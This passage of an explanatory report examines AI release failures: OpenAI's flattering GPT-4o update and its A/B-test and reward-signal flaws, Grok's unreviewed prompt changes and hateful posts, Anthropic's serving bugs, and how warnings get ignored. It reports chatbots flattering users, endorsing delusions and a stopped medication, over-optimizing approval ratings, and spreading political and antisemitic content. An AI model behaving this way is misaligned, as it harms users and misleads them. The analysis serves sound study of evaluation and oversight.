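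Willison (2025) considers the biggest miss to be letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the expert testers, in a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that such a release involves hundreds of measurements, and researchers who spend their careers improving them will naturally trust them over a feeling. He also notes that slightly odd models are common and that it is hard to say what is wrong with them.

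A sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch, because OpenAI could have treated a bad score as it treated its deception results, as something to watch and improve. The case resembles the earlier example of a company with both a missing test and a lax launch rule, where fixing only one changes nothing. But OpenAI's rule did not make the launch inevitable. The company describes a real decision in which all the numbers supported launching, and a bad score would probably have carried more weight than a tester's unease did. The missing test therefore looks like a larger factor than the lack of a blocking rule.

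The rollout ran from Thursday, April 24, to Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. The fault therefore reached users for four to five days, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's estimate.

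The company had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. The release notes also lacked detail, so users who noticed a change in ChatGPT's manner that weekend had little information to explain it.

### Three checks with one blind spot

A series of checks can be much weaker than it looks if the checks share a blind spot, a kind of fault that all of them miss for the same reason. Suppose a company runs three checks and each one misses 10 percent of faults. If the misses are independent, the share of faults that gets past all three is

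0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that 5 percent of faults escape all three checks for one common reason, while each check still misses 10 percent overall. Each check must then miss another 5 percentage points out of the remaining 95, which is a rate of about 5.3 percent. If those other misses are independent, the share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5 percent.

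Out of 1,000 faults, the company expects to release one and actually releases 50.

To find this out, the company has to measure how often the checks miss the same faults, because each check on its own still catches 90 percent. With the shared blind spot, the second check misses about 53 percent of the faults that the first missed, compared with 10 percent if the checks were independent. A company could estimate this overlap by deliberately training a few faulty models, including one that flatters users, and putting them through its review to see which checks catch them.

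The same arithmetic is useful for deciding which check to add. A fourth check as good as the others but with the same blind spot lowers the share of faults that gets through from 5.01 percent to 5.00 percent. A much worse check that misses half of all faults, but independently of the others, lowers it to 2.5 percent.

These figures are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real ones. OpenAI's checks also failed for partly different reasons. The offline evaluation had no specific test for sycophancy, while in the A/B test, users' pleasure at being flattered counted in the model's favor. But both failures came from judging the model mainly by how capable it was and how much people liked it. The A/B test was especially unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the training.

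Expert testing differed most from the other checks, and it was the only one to give a hint of trouble. OpenAI concluded that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measures. By the arithmetic above, even an unreliable check can be worth keeping if it fails for different reasons from the others, although a company still needs a way to act on what it finds.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

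In its account, OpenAI promised several changes:

- to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even on the basis of rough measures or testers' judgments when the A/B test looks good
- to add sycophancy tests to the release process
- to give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before launch
- to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

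In July 2025, Georgetown Law found no independent evidence about whether OpenAI had made any of the fixes it had described. The company had described them only in general terms and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provided some evidence. It includes a sycophancy test in which staff give the model a fixed set of messages that could draw out flattery and score its answers, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. Compared with GPT-4o in early A/B tests, the main model gave sycophantic answers 69 percent less often to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users.

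These improvements are large, but the comparison is with the GPT-4o of that summer, so it doesn't show how the withdrawn April version would have scored. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the same grader produced both the training and test scores, the model may have learned partly to satisfy that grader. This would repeat the April problem of using one measure both to train a model and to judge it. OpenAI doesn't say in the card's section on sycophancy whether the graders were the same.

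OpenAI also appears to have begun documenting smaller updates. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* compares the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with the one that replaced it on October 3, 2025. For that update, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations in which a user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. It made the tests hard by building them around cases that its existing models handled badly. In April, OpenAI had updated the default model with release notes that gave little detail and no such comparison.

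The promise to block launches is harder to verify. To block a launch, a rule has to state what triggers it, what happens then and who decides. OpenAI already had such a rule for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. Leaders can still overrule the advisers, but an investigator would know whose decision to look for. Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorized the release of the April model update and what results the update had needed to achieve.

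The GPT-5 card's section on sycophancy gives scores but no level at which OpenAI would have stopped the launch. By late 2026, the company was holding models back for other reasons. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes an OpenAI document of November 18, 2026, which followed a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, it now has to pass a safety review, and OpenAI also tests whether it follows its intended behavior. The model has to pass another safety review before public release. The company said it had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

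That is good evidence that a safety concern can now delay an OpenAI release. It is weaker evidence that sycophancy could, because EconoTimes doesn't mention sycophancy and people are unlikely to worry about it as much as a break-in. OpenAI appears to have kept its promise to test for sycophancy, and it has made some progress on explaining small updates. It is still unknown whether a bad sycophancy score alone would stop a popular update.

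### Grok's unreviewed instructions

Grok answers questions publicly on X when users tag it in a post. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. According to Newsday (2025), xAI fixed the problem the same day.

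xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification". It had a review process for changes to the prompt, but somebody had circumvented it, the company admitted in a statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes. This is a different failure from OpenAI's. A reviewer who saw an instruction to push one political topic would probably have objected, and even a short trial would have shown Grok changing the subject.

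It was also the second such case in three months. In February, Grok had been instructed to censor criticism of Musk and President Trump. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said then that an employee who had not yet absorbed the company's culture had made the change without asking anyone. His explanation follows the old view of human error, which blames the individual. It may describe the employee fairly, but it doesn't explain why one person could change what a public chatbot told everybody. By May xAI had a formal review process, but its software evidently still let someone put a new prompt into use without review.

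In May, the company did address the system by promising to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to prevent employees from changing them without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI was setting up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers its automated systems missed.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, to code that runs before a user's post reaches the model. The update unexpectedly added old instructions to the ones Grok was supposed to receive. xAI noticed bad answers on the morning of July 8 and switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m., roughly 16 hours after the update.

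xAI's normal tests were fairly thorough on paper. Staff first test a new model alone. They then connect it to Grok's prompt and tools and test the whole arrangement, including with simulated versions of the kinds of people who use X. They also do red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior. But the July update changed the instructions after such tests, so the Grok that answered people on July 8 was not the one that had passed. xAI's statement doesn't say whether anyone reviewed the code change itself. The checks that the company had promised in May were for edits to the prompt, and a programmer changing nearby code might not have thought that they applied.

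To find the cause, xAI changed parts of Grok's instructions to see which ones mattered. OpenAI did not report experiments of this kind. xAI blamed three instructions: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to copy the attitude of whatever thread it was in, including hateful threads. xAI said that the problem had nothing to do with the underlying model and that no other service using that model was affected.

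Outsiders had reasons to doubt that this explanation was complete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI deliberately added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The company removed that line on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In *No, Grok, No*, written before xAI gave its explanation, the blogger thezvi thought that one new line could not have done so much, because it would not have had this effect on rival chatbots. He suspected that xAI had also retrained the model. By his account, Grok's answers had become noticeably more biased after that weekend's upgrade and then got worse.

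People who used Grok privately reported no such behavior, which supports xAI's claim that the fault was in the instructions for the public version. xAI named the three lines it considered responsible but published no results from its experiments, so nobody else can tell whether the old instructions would have done as much damage without the new line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI added deliberately. If that line did contribute, part of the July failure came from a change xAI intended, and it matters whether anyone tested that change first.

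The July episode also exposed a gap in the May promises. Willison (2025) searched the prompts xAI had published on GitHub and could not find the line about offending people who are politically correct, so someone checking there that evening would have seen nothing wrong. Because xAI was publishing its prompts by hand, he recommended that it publish each one automatically when it goes into use.

After July, xAI deleted the old instructions and restructured the system. It tested the result on the X threads that had provoked the bad answers and added further checks before release. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) records that in March 2026 X was investigating new racist and offensive posts by Grok. Grok wrote these in response to users' prompts, and they may have had a different cause, so they don't show that the July repairs failed, though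 they make it harder to believe that a stray piece of code was Grok's only problem.

A company can change what users get without changing the model or its instructions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a drop in the quality of its Claude models in August and early September 2025 to three bugs in the systems that run them. InfoQ (2025) gives the details. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers and, at its worst hour, affected 16 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Another, a wrong setting on some servers, corrupted answers from three models for four to nine days. The third, a fault in the compiler that translates code for the chips, affected a smaller model for almost two weeks.

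The bugs produced different symptoms on different machines, so users' complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Testing the model before release would have missed both the bad answers from faulty servers and the praise for Hitler. To catch these faults, a company has to test the complete system that people use, repeat the tests whenever any part changes, and keep running some of them afterwards.

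### What stricter gates cost

Testing every change takes time and money. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened its controls, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports about 20 percent extra computing during development and expects longer waits between releases. OpenAI has since acknowledged that requiring stronger evidence slows its launches, but says the evidence also makes it more confident in them.

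Those controls are for models that could do serious damage. For an ordinary chatbot update, the better objection is that delaying it often delays a repair. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday night in April 2025 to protect people from the flattering model. A rule requiring a week of testing for every prompt change would have left the problem in place for another week. Strict rules can also encourage people to go around them. Staff are more likely to skip a slow review than a quick one, though xAI hasn't explained why its employee avoided review in May.

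The usual response is to release in stages and make it easy to restore the old version. A company gives the new version to 1 percent of users and expands the release only if it sees no problems. If the product has 500 million weekly users, a fault caught in the first stage reaches about 5 million of them. A company that can restore the old version within minutes can start a release with less certainty that the new one works.

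OpenAI had tried its April update on a small group of users in an A/B test, and it took their approval as a reason to release it. The group was probably large enough for the fault to appear. If a bad kind of answer appears once in 10,000 conversations, the chance that it never appears in 30,000 conversations is (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 5 percent, so even a small trial is very likely to produce an example. Someone must still recognize the example as a fault. A volunteer who has agreed to report anything strange might do so, as might an employee who reads a sample of the conversations, but a thumbs-up from a pleased user won't help. The volunteer phase that OpenAI promised is therefore a more useful change than a larger A/B test would have been.

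Rolling back a release also has limits. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o, and doing so could not help a person who had already stopped taking medication with ChatGPT's encouragement. An agent that can break into another company's servers may do its damage with the first bad action. Staged release suits faults that do little harm in each conversation and that someone can notice quickly. It is a poor substitute for testing beforehand when a single failure could be severe or permanent.

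A company can reduce the conflict by matching its checks to the type of change. Staff should be able to return to a version that has already passed its tests without new approval, even at night. A new instruction or a change to the surrounding code could go through a short automatic test of the complete system, and a newly trained model through a longer review. Going by xAI's own account of July 2025, a short automatic test on threads like those that provoked Grok would probably have caught the old instructions before they reached anyone, and if it had missed them, staff could have removed them without review.

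## User approval and engagement as measures of a good model

OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 largely because people in an A/B test seemed to like it. A/B testing, a standard practice at internet companies, is a good way to find out which of two versions people click on more, but it is harder to determine whether that version is better for the people using it.

### What an A/B test estimates

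An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the version itself. The company learns the average difference on the measures it chose to record, over the days or weeks of the test.

Small differences take a lot of data. Suppose half of all ratings are thumbs-up and the company wants to notice a change of one percentage point. The usual formula for the number of ratings in each group is

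n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the approval rate and d is the change. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real change. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.01, n comes to 39,200, or roughly 40,000 ratings per group.

A harm that strikes one conversation in 10,000 would appear about four times among those 40,000, so a trial this small will very likely contain an example, but the averages won't reveal it. Even if all four people clicked thumbs-down, approval would fall by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point, and detecting a change that small would take about 390 million ratings per group. Counting the harmful conversations directly takes far less data. The company would still need a way to recognize them, and about 235,000 conversations per group to notice that a new version had doubled the harm from one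 conversation in 10,000 to two.

Users may also approve of responses that harm them. If ChatGPT tells someone who has stopped taking medication that it is proud of them, they may well click thumbs-up, and the harmful response then raises the average rating.

Averages can also hide a large loss to a small group. If approval rises 2 points among 95 percent of users and falls 20 points among the other 5 percent, the average still rises by 0.9 points. Short tests can miss problems too, because a compliment that is pleasant in the first week may be tiresome or harmful by the tenth. In its first public explanation of the April failure, quoted by Georgetown Law, OpenAI said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback".

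The test compares the new version only with the current one. If both flatter people equally, the test will show no difference. A series of updates could each pass even if each one flatters people slightly more than the last.

### Version HH

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November, gives the fullest account of how OpenAI used these comparisons. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

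In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told reporters that this was controversial because until then the company had cared whether its demonstrations impressed people, not how many used them. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and ran A/B tests with users on the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One version, called HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss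 the sycophancy. OpenAI's own account is milder, saying that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the company didn't count the Slack discussion as part of testing.

After users complained, OpenAI withdrew HH and restored the previous version, GG, from late March. But chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. HH had presumably outperformed a version that was already too sycophantic.

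Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, told the Times that the company looks at whether people return to ChatGPT, since returning shows that it is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Usefulness plausibly explains most return visits, but people also go back to things that are bad for them. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, because unhappy people may turn to ChatGPT more. Either way, a rise in usage is poor evidence that users are doing well.

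Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the study gave safety researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. OpenAI introduced such nudges only months later. If an A/B test treats more usage as success, a nudge that gets people to take breaks would count as a failure. The problem is worse with delusions. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues linking chatbots' endorsement of users' delusions to longer, more engaged conversations. A company that measures engagement could therefore count some of its worst conversations as successes.

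OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating. In October 2025, at a time of intense competition, Turley told staff that this safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI evidently still targeted return visits after HH.

In May 2025, Lambert rejected the idea that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose. He had talked to leading people who train chatbots' behavior at several companies, and he reported that increasing retention was far from being one of their concerns. His account is consistent with the Times's if the people who trained the versions were not the ones who compared return visits. HH would have done better in that comparison regardless of what anyone intended.

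### Choosing the highest reading

User approval is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developer wants. A simple example with invented numbers shows what happens when a developer picks the candidate model with the highest approval.

Suppose a candidate's approval reading is the sum of its real benefit to users and its agreeableness, each measured from the average candidate. The two are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), with variances of 1 for benefit and 4 for agreeableness. Variance measures how much candidates differ, so here they differ more in how much they agree with people than in how much they help. The expected contribution of each part to a reading is proportional to its variance. For a candidate that reads 3 points above average,

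expected benefit = 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6

expected agreeableness = 3 × 4/(1 + 4) = 2.4.

The version that wins on approval is probably somewhat better than average and much more flattering, but there is about a 25 percent chance that its real benefit is below average. These estimates already assume that the developer measures approval perfectly, so a larger A/B test wouldn't help.

Trying more candidates raises both parts of the score. The best of 10 candidates scores 3.44 points above average, of which 0.69 is benefit and 2.75 is agreeableness. The best of 100 scores 5.61 points above average, of which 1.12 is benefit and 4.49 is agreeableness. If agreeableness is harmless, this method is wasteful but still improves the chatbot. If each point of agreeableness does a quarter of a point of damage, the damage cancels the benefit, and the method is no better than choosing at random. If each point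 does more damage than that, choosing at random is better.

The result also depends on how much the candidates differ in agreeableness. If the variance in agreeableness were 0.25 instead of 4, benefit would account for 2.4 points of a reading of 3. Approval is therefore a good guide only when the candidates flatter people about equally.

How agreeable a model is may be related to how much it benefits users. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* gives one reason to expect the most agreeable candidate models to be less accurate. If they are, a high approval or engagement score would depend even less on how much the model benefits users.

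### Training on approval and testing with it

A developer can use approval as a launch test, a reward signal or both. A launch test only chooses among finished models, so it can favor a flattering candidate but cannot make any candidate more flattering. A reward signal acts throughout training and can produce flattery that no earlier version had.

In April 2025, OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Its staff later concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Georgetown Law reports that Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

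Lambert offers a more technical explanation. Developers usually train a reward model, which scores answers, on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. OpenAI seems to have trained one to predict the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that users gave to single answers. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up has usually not seen a franker one to compare it with. Lambert thinks this reward was too easy to over-optimize, meaning training kept raising the score after the answers had stopped getting better.

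Lambert also quotes John Schulman, an AI researcher, on whether the person who judges an answer should be the same person who wrote the prompt, which few people have studied. The excerpt suggests that sycophancy is likely when one person does both. For example, a poet rating comments on their own poem has much more reason to favor praise than a stranger paid to rate them.

Using approval both to train an AI system and to decide whether to launch it weakens the launch test. In the model above, training on approval raises agreeableness, so candidates with different amounts of approval training will differ more in agreeableness, and approval scores are least informative when they do. Because the developer is testing the system with the same signal used to train it, a high score mostly confirms that the training worked.

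Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one researcher warned in 2021 about "sycophant models" that pursue human approval above all else, and that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy by 2022. In 2023, Anthropic researchers tested models of human preference on 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. According to Georgetown Law's summary, the preference models often favored a well-written answer that affirmed the misconception over a more accurate one.

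### How much agreement people want

Several experiments have since tested directly whether people prefer sycophantic models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an answer that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns of live chat.

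Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the sycophantic model 8 or 9 percent more, depending on the kind of trust, and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again. They were 25 percent more convinced they had been right and 10 percent less willing to make amends. The effects were larger for people who only imagined a dispute. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those given unsympathetic answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those given sycophantic answers.

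The size of the preference is less certain than it looks. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they told the other model in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people tended to take neutral answers as approval. They also recorded only whether participants said they would return, not whether they did.

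In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with the ordinary chatbot, which had no such instructions. They first measured each version on standard tests.

| Version | Affirms the user | Accepts the user's framing | Takes both sides of the same conflict | Accuracy after repeated pushback |
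| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 50% | 20% | 19% | 82% |
| Ordinary | 78% | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 59% | 41% | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 72% | 63% | 9% |

In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions with an ordinary, objective or sycophantic version of a chatbot. On five-point scales, they gave the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and the ordinary one 4.41. For trust, the scores were 3.73 and 4.26. Neither of the two sycophantic versions did significantly better than the ordinary one. Another 198 people used the versions for feedback on emails, and the final emails were about equally good across versions. The instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as how much it agreed, so people may have objected to how the objective version disagreed with them.

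In *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, Lee (2026) reports that Braden Hall and William Hart found a similar pattern among 438 people who discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those with an agreeable chatbot enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again, while those with one that challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer messages. An ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the agreeable one.

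In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence against the idea that people generally like flattery. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide an investment or how much money to share with a stranger. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. For a deliberately sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, in a choice with real consequences, although the statistical evidence for that is weak.

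The ordinary chatbot also had some benefits despite its bias. It moved people's decisions away from their first inclinations, although 82 percent of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the opposite. It made people slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer.

These results suggest that people like about as much agreement as today's chatbots already give. They rate a chatbot lower for agreeing much less, but they don't rate it higher for agreeing more. If so, approval metrics would keep a chatbot near its present level of sycophancy rather than increase it without limit. But the present level is already high. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed people's actions 49 percent more often than other humans did.

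HH is hard to reconcile with the experiments, because it was apparently more sycophantic than GG and users still preferred it. One explanation is that users liked HH despite the flattery because it was better in other ways, since the update also changed memory and other features. Another is that the sycophantic chatbots in the experiments were crude. A researcher who writes "agree with the user" into a prompt is guessing at what people enjoy, while training on millions of clicks can select for what they do enjoy. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the A/B results for versions trained with and without the thumbs signal.

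### The case for asking users

Approval and return visits remain useful measures for much of what chatbots do. Users know whether the code ran or the recipe worked, which staff usually don't. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. People also seem to judge fairly well when a chatbot will help them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants asked for AI advice more often on the decisions where they later found it useful.

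Some people value affirmation for good reasons. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT. Some users said they could no longer trust its opinion of their work, but others defended its affirming style, including one who identified as a mental health professional.

Companies could rely on their staff's taste instead of users', but staff have biases too. Lambert notes that many people at leading AI companies use carefully written prompts or special versions of the models, which takes them further from the average user's experience. The Model Behavior team was right about HH, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as having spent years turning ChatGPT from a cautious robot into a warm friend. A team like that could easily miss a fault it had helped create.

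Users' preferences can also last well beyond the first week. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, were still choosing it every day. Many protested that the newer model was cold. Their approval ratings would look the same whether they knew what was good for them or had become dependent on a chatbot that flattered them.

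What users write is often more informative than what they click. The A/B test favored HH, but within days of its full release, users had publicly explained what was wrong with it. Users can also rate a good answer poorly. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices working on machine-learning problems, one participant was wrong about why a model was performing badly. The less sycophantic of two chatbots contradicted this explanation, but the participant still believed it and rated that chatbot unreliable. Yet participants as a group felt that they had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot. At least in this person's case, asking participants about their progress would have led a developer to a better conclusion than asking about the chatbot's reliability.

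### Other ways to judge a model

A developer could ask users directly about flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has people rate a chatbot on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Ratings of chatbots built to be high or low in sycophancy differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large gap. But people may be much worse at noticing ordinary flattery than the exaggerated kind. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair".

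Developers can also measure outcomes later, for example by asking people after a month whether they made up with the friend they had asked about or still use the code the model wrote. This is closer to what the developer wants to know, but it is slow and few people will reply. If 5 percent do, collecting 40,000 answers per group means contacting 800,000 people in each. The people who had the worst outcomes may also be the least likely to respond. Delayed outcomes are probably more useful for checking the quick measures than for approving a particular update. A company could check which quick measures in its past releases predicted how people were doing a month later, and stop relying on the others.

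Explicit sycophancy tests are faster and don't depend on whether anyone enjoyed the answer. In the study of warm models, researchers asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X", and compared the error rates. Questions the model got wrong both times cancel out, leaving the errors that the user's belief caused.

Even an imperfect test of this kind would help a lot in the model of benefit and agreeableness. Suppose the test measures agreeableness with a random error of variance 1. For a candidate with an approval reading of 3 and a sycophancy score of s, both measured from the average,

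expected benefit = (3 − 0.8s) / 1.8.

A candidate with an average sycophancy score has an expected benefit of about 1.7, compared with about 0.3 for one that scores 3 points above average, a difference that the A/B test alone would not have shown.

Developers need more than one test because sycophancy takes several forms. Naveed and Fain's mildly and strongly sycophantic versions affirmed users equally often, so a developer who measured only affirmation would have missed the difference. The strong version was far more likely to tell both people in a conflict that they were right, and it gave up correct answers much more readily. The prompts should also include users who are right, since otherwise a model could get a perfect score by contradicting everybody. A developer who trains on the test scores, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, needs a separate test for the launch.

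The developer must then decide how much a bad sycophancy score matters. If the score is one part of a weighted total, a large enough gain in coding or approval can make up for any amount of flattery. OpenAI made a similar trade when it returned to GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further and lose the gains in math, science and coding. That may have been reasonable, since those gains helped many people, but it kept a version that the chief executive considered too sycophantic.

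Alternatively, the developer could set a limit on agreeableness that gains elsewhere cannot offset. Suppose the developer could measure agreeableness exactly and rejected every candidate more than 1 point above average. If a candidate scored 3 on approval and passed, at least 2 of those points would have to come from real benefit. For such candidates, real benefit would average about 2.4 points, compared with 0.6 without the limit. However, only about 6 percent of the candidates that scored 3 would pass, so users would wait longer for improvements, including ones unrelated to flattery.

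A limit works better for common faults than for rare ones. To be reasonably confident that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, a developer needs about 30,000 typical conversations without a case. Testing with prompts designed to provoke the harm takes far fewer trials, but doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. The developer should set the limit before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that the favored candidate meets.

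## Warnings that were noticed and did not stop the work

When a developer sets a limit in advance, managers know what to do about the faults it covers. Many warnings fall outside such limits, such as a tester's feeling that a model is slightly off or an alert about odd network traffic, and somebody has to decide on the spot whether to stop. Investigators find such a warning after most serious failures, and people then say the company ignored it.

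In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack its AI agents had carried out in July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Ignoring a sign and missing one need different fixes, and "ignoring" can itself mean more than one thing.

### What "ignored" can mean

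When people say that a company ignored a warning, any of four things may have happened:

- Nobody recognized the sign. It was in a log or a conversation, but no one who saw it thought it meant trouble.
- Someone recognized it, but it never reached a person who could stop the work.
- A person who could stop the work heard the warning, weighed it and went ahead.
- People had seen the sign so often without harm that they accepted it as normal.

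Better monitoring can reveal a sign that nobody recognized, but it doesn't help when a manager has already heard a warning and overruled it. People who see a problem but think it is normal won't report it, even if reporting is faster. Overruling a warning may not be a mistake, since some warnings are false alarms. When OpenAI launched an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it knew that some testers had doubts but gave more weight to its metrics.

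An overruled warning can be hard to tell from one that people accepted as normal, because the work continues either way. The difference is in what people were thinking, so the best evidence is what they wrote at the time. A manager who overrules a warning usually has a reason why it doesn't justify stopping, and may have argued about it. People who regard the warning as normal don't see a decision to make, so they leave a routine log entry or no record at all.

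### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. Her main case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the shuttle's two booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

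The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. But when engineers took the boosters apart after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they found that gas had eaten into one. They worked out how much erosion a ring could suffer and still seal, concluded that the damage was well below that limit, and noted that the second ring was a backup. More damage appeared in 1984 and 1985, some of it worse.

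In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes a repeated sequence at NASA and its contractor. When a sign of danger appeared, they formally acknowledged that the risk had increased, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk, and launched. Each safe flight then became part of the evidence at the next review.

Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had begun by suspecting that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. She also concluded that each decision to accept damage had made the next one look reasonable, and she argues that the signs were much less clear at the time than they later seemed. Flights with damage alternated with flights without it, and by 1985 damage was common enough to seem routine.

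On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching with the boosters' O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for the morning was far colder. NASA's booster managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and withdrew the advice. The senior officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

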